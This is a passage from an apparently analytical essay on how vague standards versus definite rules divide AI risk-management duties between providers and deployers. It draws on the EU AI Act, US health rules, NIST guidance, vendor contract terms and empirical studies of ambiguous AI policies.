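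Rules also go out of date. Dickinson argues that US agencies avoid updating their rules, or replace them with informal guidance that gets less public scrutiny, because the required procedures are slow and legally risky. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that existing EU standards do not yet adequately reflect what is distinctive about AI agents. Rewriting rules more often could keep them current, but in the invented example a rewrite costs the centre €1 million, and 10,000 deployers spend €20 million on learning the new version. A standard, by contrast, can stay the same while its application changes, so a deployer has to reconsider how to apply it only when its own tools or patients change.

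Detailed rules also encourage box-ticking. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, studied the UK's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, as it moved towards broad principles such as treating customers fairly. Her example is a rule that firms must carry out all orders for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A firm could get around the rule by combining small orders, and some customers would be better off with slower trading. A clinic could similarly get around a rule to score fifty notes by choosing its fifty simplest appointments.

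Regulators can use general principles to punish harmful conduct that no specific rule covers. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined them. The regulator relied only on two general principles, about care and risk management, to fine Citigroup £4 million and make it give up £9.96 million in profits. New technology will probably cause many harms that no rule-writer has imagined.

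A central rule saves small deployers money only if it is short enough for them to use. Small firms may find principles easier, as the regulator itself argued, and its rulebook still ran to several thousand pages after some pruning. In the invented example, following the rule costs €2,000, but a clinic could easily spend more than €20,000 on a manual of that length. Black argues that beyond a certain point extra precision makes the law less certain, because longer rules have more gaps and contradictions.

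### What local judgement needs

These are good arguments for letting someone near the patient decide, if that person has the information and capacity to decide well. A small practice is often short of both. Local knowledge lowers the risk only when the organisation also has technical knowledge and the time to act on both.

Financial regulators had trouble with this even among banks. Black argues that principles can strengthen a firm's compliance staff when that staff is already strong, but may overload a weak one. In a survey she cites, more than 40% of financial institutions said their systems for risks such as legal and compliance risk were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk. A clinic with no compliance staff starts from a worse position than these institutions.

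The regulator also broke fair treatment down into six goals, published examples of good and poor practice, and examined how firms designed, marketed and sold their products. Black argues that principles work only where regulator and firm trust each other and deal with each other closely, and where firms can predict enforcement. A health regulator could not maintain that relationship with ten thousand clinics for what it costs to write one vague sentence. If it issues only the sentence, the clinics take on the work that comes with principles but get little of the help.

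Firms may also fail to use their freedom. Many are unsure what the regulator would accept, so they behave as cautiously as they would under detailed rules. Others buy similar systems from the same consultants, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in such purchases. Box-ticking can also continue under principles. Krawiec, writing about US laws that reduce the liability of organisations with "effective" internal compliance structures, found little evidence that these structures prevent misconduct and argues that they may be largely window-dressing. By 2010 principles had lost much of their appeal in finance, and Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, asked what could be learned about them from the financial crisis.

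Dickinson's reliance on judges has a different weakness. A court that decides what "reasonable care" means is also a central decision-maker, but it decides later and only in the cases that people bring. A patient who never learns that a scribe changed a dose won't sue, so other clinics won't learn from the mistake.

Black also cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who advises regulators to match the form of a rule to the firm. Regulators can negotiate over principles with well-intentioned, well-informed firms, while definite rules work better on firms that are neither. Many clinics are well-intentioned but badly informed. They would probably follow a definite rule gladly, even though they don't need one to force them to behave.

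The centre could therefore offer both, by publishing a definite set of checks that counts as enough and letting any deployer with an unusual case justify something else. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. Reed and colleagues explain that the AI Act has a version for providers, who are presumed to comply if they follow the EU's technical standards.

Suppose a rule fits 9,000 of the 10,000 deployers fairly well, so that they lose an average of €5,000 each, and fits the other 1,000 very badly, so that they lose €100,000 each. With all costs included, applying the rule to everyone costs €166 million, and giving everyone a standard instead costs €200 million. If the 9,000 follow the rule and the 1,000 make their own judgement, the total falls to €84 million.

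Getting the right deployers to opt out is difficult. A hospital with an unusual use saves €18,000 by following the standard checks anyway, and it may well do so if the bad fit harms its patients but not its budget. Someone therefore also has to write clear limits on who may use the safe harbour.

### Putting the duty on the provider

So far, the discussion has assumed that deployers must do the work, whether they follow a rule or interpret a standard. Some scholars of the economics of accident law have long argued that the duty should instead fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, often called the cheapest cost avoider.

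For many AI failures, the provider can fix the problem at the lowest total cost. Suppose an AI medical scribe confuses two drugs with similar names, and the provider can fix this for €300,000. If it doesn't, 10,000 deployers each spend €500 a year looking for the error, or €5 million a year in total, and some will still miss it. The provider can recover the €300,000 by charging each customer an average of €30. If it charges per doctor, practices pay roughly in proportion to their size, whereas the expense of checking for the error themselves would have burdened small practices most.

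Moving the duty from deployers to providers can save money even if the duty stays vague. Fifty providers spending €200,000 each on interpreting "reasonable care" would spend €10 million in total, while 10,000 deployers spending €20,000 each would spend €200 million. The duty may well stay vague, since *Regulating AI Agents* notes that both the EU's standards for high-risk systems and its code of practice leave providers considerable discretion over how they comply. A provider could use that discretion to choose the checks that are cheapest for itself, but a regulator can examine 50 interpretations far more closely than 10,000.

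The argument fails when the harm depends on how people use the system. Reed and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires a developer to document known risks of bias in its training data, but not to predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt will differ from those in London, which it probably couldn't do. Similarly, an AI scribe's provider can measure how often the tool mishears drug names, but it can't easily know that one clinic has moved the scribe from routine check-ups to psychiatric assessments, or that the clinic's doctors have stopped reading the drafts by late afternoon. The provider would have to watch every customer to prevent those harms, while the clinic could easily notice them itself.

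Many errors happen only if the model invents a symptom and the doctor then signs the note. Calfee and Craswell examined accidents in which both the injurer's and the victim's care matters. If the injurer may have to pay, the victim has less reason to be careful. If the law refuses to compensate careless victims, the injurer has less reason to be careful, because the victim's mistake may free it from paying. They conclude that courts could in theory correct both sides' incentives, but that this would be very hard in practice.

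Something similar could happen between a provider and a clinic, though here a third person, the patient, suffers the harm. Doctors have less reason to read the drafts if the clinic can pass every claim up to the provider, and the provider has less reason to fix the model if a doctor's signature releases it from liability. Giving each side a duty that doesn't depend on the other's failure would help. The provider could be required to test the model and publish its error rates for different kinds of appointment, and the clinic to decide which appointments to use it for and check the notes. The published rates would also save the clinic work, because it could start from known weaknesses instead of discovering them on its own patients.

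## What the legal texts and contracts assign to whom

Laws and contracts already divide AI risk management between providers and deployers. Their wording shows who has to make each risk judgement and how much central rule-makers have already decided, but not whether anyone does the work. Doctors at a hospital with a faultless oversight policy may still sign notes without reading them.

### Deployer duties in the AI Act

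The AI Act defines a deployer as any person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. A doctor who owns a practice is therefore a deployer, but when a doctor works for a hospital group, the deployer is normally the hospital.

Most deployer duties are in Article 26, which covers only high-risk systems. A scribe that only drafts notes may well fall outside it, so a better example is a small manufacturer that buys a tool to rank job applicants. Article 26 will not apply to such tools until 2 December 2027, so nobody has a record of complying with it yet. The table lists its main duties, based on the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

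| Duty | What the text fixes | What the deployer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system as instructed | The provider writes the instructions | Which measures are "appropriate" to make sure staff follow them |
| Put people in charge of oversight | They need competence, training, authority and support | How much of each is "necessary" |
| Check the input data | Only data under the deployer's control count | Whether the data are "sufficiently representative" |
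| Monitor the system and suspend it if it may present a risk | Whom to tell | Whether there is "reason to consider" that it presents one |
| Keep the system's logs | At least six months | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer |
| Inform workers and the people it helps to decide about | Workers must hear before the employer first uses it | What to tell applicants about it |

The fixed requirements mostly concern records and notices. The manufacturer can meet the requirement to keep logs for six months without consulting anyone. But Article 26 does not specify how much training the person overseeing the rankings needs, or how many rankings they should check.

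Even a defined term can leave the manufacturer to decide what is reasonable. The manufacturer must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk "within the meaning of Article 79(1)". That article takes its definition from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose.

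How much the manufacturer must work out for itself depends partly on how well the provider writes the instructions for use. By definition, the provider supplies these instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The provider also indicates the human oversight measures, and the deployer, here the manufacturer, organises its staff to carry them out. An instruction to read every tenth rejected application gives the manufacturer something close to a rule, while a bare recommendation of human review gives it a standard.

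Article 26's monitoring duty is easier for banks to meet because financial institutions satisfy it by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial services law. Those rules are also vague in places, but banks have compliance staff who know them. Article 26 has no equivalent provision for hospitals, schools or small manufacturers.

The manufacturer must also find out whether Article 26 covers its copy of the tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of the same type and model share the exemption. An employer that buys a ranking tool in 2028 would need to know when the provider sold the first copy and what it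 has changed since, and probably only the provider can answer that. The exemption is temporary for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

### A rights assessment without a pass mark

Article 27 also requires a written assessment of how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must write one. The manufacturer doesn't have to. It is less clear whether a private school that screens applicants with AI must do so, because Article 27 does not define a public service.

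If the school is covered, it must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval, and it sets no level of risk at which the school must drop its plan. Even if the school concluded that the tool could wrongly reject disabled applicants, it would still decide whether its own safeguards were good enough. Discrimination law would also apply, but usually only after someone had lost a place.

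The Act reduces the paperwork in several ways. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the provider. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must produce a template questionnaire. The older wording, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, required the rights assessment to complement any data protection assessment. A deployer can now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. These measures should save a small school a good deal of time, though a provider's assessment can't describe applicants the provider has never seen.

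The 2026 amendment also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and then restrict access, keep records and delete the data afterwards. The amendment states that it creates no duty to look for bias. A large employer with a data protection team might use this permission, but a small one probably won't, so applicants to the large employer may be the only ones who benefit.

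### Training staff to no particular level

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every AI system an organisation uses in its work, so it covers the clinic and its scribe. It originally required organisations to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, after complaints about the burden on smaller firms, it has required them only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee any individual's level.

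The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make "an informed deployment" of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not specify how much literacy is enough. The measures must account for what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on. One video for all staff might therefore be too little for a clinic where the receptionist uses a chatbot for letters and the doctors use an AI scribe.

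According to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation can choose any training from self-study to advanced courses. It needs no certificate or AI officer, and the authorities do not routinely check its measures in advance, but the organisation's decisions should be "plausible and understandable". The regulator suggests working out who uses which systems and with what risks, designing the training to match, and then recording and reviewing it. It also suggests non-binding topics for the training.

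The clinic could meet Article 4 by sending its doctors on a free online course and still face the breach-of-care claim that the regulator warns about. If the scribe recorded a symptom that the patient never reported and a doctor missed the error, the patient's lawyer could argue that the course should have covered such errors. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the country's liability law. The 2026 amendment reduced what a regulator can demand of the clinic in advance, but courts may still expect as much as before.

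For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". The manufacturer must therefore decide what level of skill the person watching the ranking tool needs, though it doesn't have to bring its whole staff up to a set level.

### What the law asks of providers

Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties under the AI Act. They must run a quality management system, register the product, and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. Under Article 25, a deployer can take on these duties unintentionally by giving a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. If the manufacturer used an ordinary chatbot to rank its job applicants, writing a paragraph of instructions for the chatbot might be enough to trigger these duties.

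The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the new provider technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The 2026 amendment allows fines for companies that refuse. These duties don't apply, however, if the original provider has "clearly specified" that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The manufacturer would then have a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to carry them out.

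Other duties to share information help firms that build products on someone else's model. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give these firms documentation. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with that system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. The AI Office may publish free template terms for these contracts, which could help a small scribe company negotiate with a much larger model developer. The clinic that buys the finished scribe is not a party to the contract.

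The Act's help for small firms likewise goes mostly to those that build AI. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. Many are also allowed to run a simpler quality management system. Documentation and quality management are provider duties, so the twelve-person clinic gains nothing directly from either measure. Deployers get the template for rights assessments and practical examples of AI literacy measures, and fines on small deployers take account of their finances.

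Legislators have sometimes left this judgement entirely to providers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A photography studio can therefore retouch wedding pictures without first assessing the safeguards in its software. "Reasonable and adequate" is as vague as any wording in Article 26, but only providers have to interpret it, and they are the ones who can change the software.

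### Official help and how far it goes

A deployer that can't interpret its duties can ask the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which opened in October 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), the desk takes questions through an online form and passes them to experts who work with the AI Office. It replies in writing. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* noted when the desk opened that its speed and reliability were still untested.

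Germany also has a national service. Härting's *The Service Desk of the Federal Network Agency* describes a self-assessment tool that gives small and medium-sized firms a rough idea of whether the Act affects their system. The service also offers short explanations, training information and a way to contact the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator refers firms to a publicly supported network of around 100 AI trainers, who advise businesses individually and run workshops. This helps the firms they reach, but 100 trainers can't spend long with each small firm in Germany.

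Official explanations often repeat the vague terms of the legal text. The summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* tells deployers to use high-risk systems according to the instructions and "with competent human oversight". It does not explain how a deployer can recognise competence, and the site says its summaries are not legally binding.

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission released draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A firm that follows them carefully could therefore still lose in court.

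The draft also leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 and to pay particular attention to small firms and local public authorities. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, but no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines. If the Article 26 guidelines come out shortly before December 2027, the manufacturer will have to train its staff and plan its checks before it knows how the Commission interprets the duty.

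### "Reasonable efforts" in US health care

The United States has a narrower rule for health care, section 92.210 of the federal health department's anti-discrimination rules. It covers hospitals, doctors' practices, insurers and others whose health programmes receive money from the department. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars them from using a "patient care decision support tool" to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

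Two further duties took effect in May 2025. The organisation must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. On its face, the duty to identify tools does not cover one that uses a patient's postcode, even where postcodes correlate with race, though the general ban on discrimination still applies.

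The rules define the tools as anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so a paper scoring chart counts. Tools for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding do not count, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. An AI scribe is hard to classify because typing up a consultation hardly supports a clinical decision, but suggesting a diagnosis probably does. The rules do not define "reasonable efforts".

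In January 2025 HHS, the federal health department, clarified the phrase somewhat in a letter. It suggested that organisations read published research, use registries of AI tools and ask vendors which inputs their products use. The department's civil rights office will judge each case separately and may consider the organisation's size and resources. Baker Donelson's *OCR Issues Dear Colleagues Letter Regarding AI in Medicine* quotes the letter's example of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer, which would have to do more than a small practice. According to McDermott, the office may also consider whether the organisation used the tool as its developer intended or customised it.

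So an organisation's size affects its legal duty, which is fair to the clinic but less obviously fair to its patients. If the hospital group and the clinic use the same biased tool, the clinic can be legally excused for missing a bias that the hospital group would be expected to find. A related rule sets a more definite threshold, requiring organisations with fifteen or more employees to appoint someone to coordinate compliance with the discrimination rules. The twelve-person clinic doesn't have to appoint anyone, but it must still make reasonable efforts to guard against bias in its tools.

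The clinic's best way to learn about a tool is probably to ask the vendor, but section 92.210 does not require the vendor to answer. A hospital group can make disclosure a condition of a large contract, while the clinic can only threaten to buy from someone else.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rules that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left Section 92.210 in place. The section is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and according to that notice the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 was still in the federal code in mid-July 2026.

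A later change may weaken the rule without altering its wording. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the health department has removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intends it, which is how biased algorithms usually do harm. Section 92.210 rests on a different statute, but that statute refers back to Title VI. So hospitals may have to keep looking for tools that use race while it becomes less clear which racial effects are unlawful.

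### Guidance that leaves the limit to others

The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, gives organisations a method for managing risk but lets them set their own limits. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm), measure (test the system) and manage (deal with the risks found).

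The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. Under the framework, organisations should set a reasonable limit themselves where law or industry norms do not. The framework can therefore help the clinic count the serious errors in its scribe's notes, but not decide whether 5% is too many. NIST advises stopping when severe harm is occurring or imminent. It also acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

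In July 2024 NIST supplemented the framework with a companion document on generative AI that lists more than 200 suggested actions. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. This would change which risks the framework mentions, but organisations would still have to choose their own limits.

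In 2023 the UK government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of writing a general AI law. Its March white paper gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government did not at first put the principles into law, partly because it worried about burdening business. In July 2024 a new government promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2025. Such a law would mainly affect providers.

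Under this approach, bodies that know each field turn general principles into practical advice. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, for example, is far more specific than a principle such as "safety", but it still leaves deployers to decide how many errors are acceptable. A business with several regulators may also have to reconcile their advice itself.

### What suppliers' terms leave to the customer

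Contracts can be more definite than laws about who must check an AI system's output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe required customers to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on output without independently confirming its accuracy. Neither company specified how much checking was enough.

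The customer also bore most of the loss. Where the law allowed it, OpenAI limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's last twelve months of fees. Anthropic used the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of fees. A self-employed adviser who paid $20 a month for a year and lost $50,000 because of a wrong answer could have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

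Business contracts raised the sums because companies pay more in fees. Both suppliers also offered to defend business customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims, but not against a patient's claim over an invented symptom. A hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, whereas a clinic usually has to accept the standard ones. Both companies publish test results for their models, but the standard terms did not oblige them to tell a clinic how often a model errs on medical notes. They also revise their terms often, so a small customer has to keep rereading them.

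These terms can also affect a customer's position under the AI Act. OpenAI's 2024 terms barred customers from using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including employment decisions. If the manufacturer ranked applicants with ChatGPT anyway, it would break its contract and might become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. OpenAI could then argue that it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses and owed the manufacturer no documentation. A court might disagree, since the terms did not mention the Act's categories. A large employer's lawyers would probably notice the problem before anyone uploaded an application, but the person choosing the tool at a small firm may not have read the terms.

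## Controlled tests of vague and clear guidance

A close reading of a law shows which decisions it leaves open, but not whether people decide differently, or check less carefully, than they would under a definite rule. Researchers can test this by giving several readers the same guidance, or by changing the guidance while keeping everything else the same. Universities are a convenient place to start because so many have had to write rules about students using AI in their assignments.

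### Fifteen student cases at twenty universities

For *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) wrote 15 short cases and worked out how the public rules of 20 Australian universities would classify each one. In 12 cases, the student uses AI to produce an outline, rewrite sentences, write one paragraph or write most of a first draft, and either discloses this, doesn't mention it or makes a false declaration. In the other three, the student finds sources with AI and verifies them, submits references that the AI invented, or discloses an AI outline in an assignment that explicitly bans AI.

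Of the 300 resulting classifications, 120 (40%) were clearly prohibited and 97 (32.3%) were potential breaches, meaning a rule might cover the conduct but its scope was unclear. Poudyal classified 27 (9%) as permitted with conditions and 56 (18.7%) as indeterminate, because the documents were insufficient or contradictory. None counted as clearly permitted, but that category required unconditional permission, and many universities allow AI once a lecturer approves it or the student discloses it. The bigger problem is that in 153 classifications, just over half, someone who had studied the documents still could not tell for certain whether the student had broken a rule.

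The table gives the number of universities in each category for five of the cases.

| What the student does | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI outline and discloses it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Has AI rewrite sentences and discloses it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Starts from a mostly AI-written draft and discloses it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
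| Finds sources with AI and verifies them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Discloses an AI outline although the assignment bans AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Poudyal measures how widely the universities differ on a case with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in each of the five categories. H is 0 if all universities fall into one category and 1 if they are spread evenly over all five. Disclosed rewriting scored 0.801, tied for the highest. Verified source-finding scored 0.381, mainly because 16 universities had no answer to it. A regulator who looked only for inconsistency would miss this gap, because universities that all lack an answer count as consistent even though their students don't know what to do.

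Only the explicit ban produced a unanimous result. When the assignment did not mention AI (first row), 11 universities had no answer about the outline, and the lecturer's ban settled all 11 cases. But the lecturer has to write that instruction, and probably a new one for each assignment.

### A default can do the work of a rule

Binding university rules did not address generative AI in 100 of the 300 combinations. Official guidance, such as web pages for students, clarified 88 of those. Non-binding guidance can therefore remove much of the uncertainty, but its effectiveness varied greatly between universities. Each count in the table is out of 15.

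| University | Binding rules silent on generative AI | Educator has discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Tasmania | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| RMIT | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Queensland University of Technology | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Monash | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The binding rules at Curtin and RMIT were both silent, and both universities gave educators discretion in 13 cases. If the educator said nothing, Curtin students could not use AI, because the university's guidance required written permission. RMIT referred students to their course requirements and had no fallback if those were silent too.

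This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep local judgement, because Curtin's lecturers were as free to decide as RMIT's. A health ministry could let each clinic choose when to use a scribe but prohibit its use in, say, psychiatric assessments unless a named doctor had approved it in writing. Each clinic would then know what was allowed by default before making any decisions of its own.

A clear default can still be a bad one. Curtin's default could stop a student from using AI harmlessly because a lecturer is slow to answer email, and Poudyal notes that getting approval can be burdensome in permission-based systems. The comparison also rests on a few universities whose guidance differs in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the default.

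### When two careful readers disagree

A second person classified 75 of the 300 combinations without seeing the first set of answers. The two coders agreed on 43, or 57.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, here about 29%. Kappa was 0.395, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.244 to 0.539.

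This could be a sign that the study is unreliable or further evidence that the rules are ambiguous, and both readings have some merit. The same two people agreed 88% of the time on how well the student's disclosure met the policy, so they were probably not careless. They had trouble specifically with judging whether the rules allowed the conduct.

But some of the disagreement may come from the categories. Half of the 32 disagreements were between "potential breach" and "clearly prohibited", and two readers can understand a rule the same way but differ on how sure they must be to call it clear. In another ten, the second coder found conditional permission where the first had found no answer. If the second coder was right about those, the 18.7% figure for indeterminate cases is too high. The first coder also had an AI agent's help in finding evidence and drafting classifications, while the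 second used no AI.

The percentages are therefore rough. The gap between Curtin and RMIT is large enough that it is probably real, though the same coder produced both figures. Even if the categories caused much of the disagreement, two people with a codebook and plenty of time often reached different answers. A student with an essay due soon has neither, but can ask the lecturer, which the coders could not do.

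### Sorting 106 business systems under a draft law

An older study found similar uncertainty about the EU's AI Act while legislators were still negotiating it. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, from March 2023, left nearly 40% of 106 AI uses unclassified. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, took the uses from ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. With partner companies, it turned the draft law into four questions: whether something was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and whether it was high-risk.

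The team classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The parts of the draft on critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety caused more than 80% of the unclear cases.

The chemical company Linde, for example, had an AI system that predicted dangers on its lorries' routes. The draft treated a "safety component" in the management of road traffic as high-risk, and the team could not tell whether a tool that warned drivers qualified as one. Another system scanned company networks for security weaknesses. It might be low-risk at an accountancy firm and high-risk at a power company, and its provider might not know which customers counted as critical infrastructure.

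The 106 examples are not a representative sample, and appliedAI wanted clearer rules, so it had some reason to point out doubtful cases. European officials told the team that most of the unclear systems could fall into the lower category. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to assume the higher one, and vendors had reported that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. If the officials and appliedAI were both right, the wording was putting companies off tools that legislators did not mean to burden. That would support the prediction that organisations give up useful tools when rules are vague, but the only evidence of companies' reluctance is what vendors told an industry initiative.

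*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that classification also depends on the expertise of the people doing it. Only the computer scientists on its team recognised some of the high-risk systems, and only the lawyer recognised others. The twelve-person clinic probably employs neither kind of expert, whereas a hospital group can put both on a committee.

Official guidance has since answered some of these questions. One question from appliedAI was which of several legal definitions of "safety component" applied to regulated products. Mondaq reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, only the AI Act's own definition counts for this purpose. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also gives examples of systems that should and should not be high-risk, but describes them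 as non-exhaustive. The law required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Article 6(3) of the final Act also added an exemption that keeps a system in a sensitive area out of the high-risk category if it meets certain conditions. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and does so once for all its customers. Providers that rely on the exemption must document their reasoning before they sell the system, and authorities may ask to see it, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* warns that the 2023 analysis did not consider this exemption, so the share of systems it classed as high-risk may be too high under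 the current law.

A study at a large company suggests that clearer definitions may not be enough. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online tool that guided employees through classification under the final Act. They watched 11 employees use it on their own AI projects, then had 67 others use it alone. Employees in the observed sessions had trouble deciding whether they had an "AI system" at all. They also struggled with "safety component", even with the right definition in front of them, because the definition is vague and there are no precedents. Some misclassified systems because they considered how someone might misuse the product instead of what it was for.

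### Experiments on vague rules and conduct

Disagreement about what a rule means would matter less if everyone erred on the side of caution. Most experiments on whether people do so are not about AI.

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared how people respond to legal rules and standards. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but their effects differed once social norms came into play. So it may be impossible to predict how the word "appropriately" will affect a doctor's behavior without knowing what the doctor's colleagues do. The vagueness might be harmless in a practice where everyone reads the drafts carefully, but a new doctor who sees the partners sign notes unread could conclude that doing so is appropriate.

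Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, separated two reasons why someone might escape punishment: the law's meaning may be unclear, or nobody may enforce it. In their survey experiments, people were less inclined to comply when the law's meaning was uncertain than when its enforcement was, although an economist would usually treat the two alike if the expected penalty were the same. An unclear duty lets people cut corners and still think of themselves as law-abiding, which is harder to do when the duty is clear but rarely enforced. Laboratory experiments have likewise found that participants often exploit an ambiguous rule to earn more money, and that ambiguity weakens the social norm against bending the rule.

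A doctor who skims a draft note gains time instead of money, but the temptation is similar. Doctors may still behave better than laboratory participants, because they have professional training, know the patient, and could face a complaint over a bad note.

Vague wording can also restrain people. *Behavioral Equity* (Feldman and Smith, 2013) discusses how broad standards and moral language can stop people from exploiting loopholes in specific rules. A clinic that scored only its fifty simplest notes would be exploiting such a loophole. The argument applies best to people who are looking for loopholes, and less to a practice manager who wants to do the right thing but can't find out what it is.

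### Managers who had just read about regulation

One experiment that did concern AI asked managers how they would use it after they had read about regulation. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 US managers in health care, retail and transport. All of them read a paragraph about companies adopting AI. A control group then read that businesses would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency, with no mention of law. The others read one of four texts at random:

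- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the approach of the federal agency for the manager's own industry
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and the ban on discrimination in hiring
- California's data privacy law

On average, managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes in the following year. Reading about the general law cut this by 0.55 processes, or 16%. Reading about existing law had a slightly larger effect, though the difference was not statistically significant. The privacy text also reduced planned adoption, but the effect was significant only after the researchers controlled for manager and firm characteristics. The text about the industry's own agency had no significant effect.

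Lee and colleagues attribute the effect of existing law to uncertainty about how courts would apply it to AI. That would fit the theory well, since negligence is among the most open standards in law. But the text also reminded managers that someone could sue them, which might put them off even if the law were perfectly clear. The weak effect of the agency text also doesn't prove that specific rules are easier to accept, because the version for transport firms described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to innovation, which was unlikely to worry managers.

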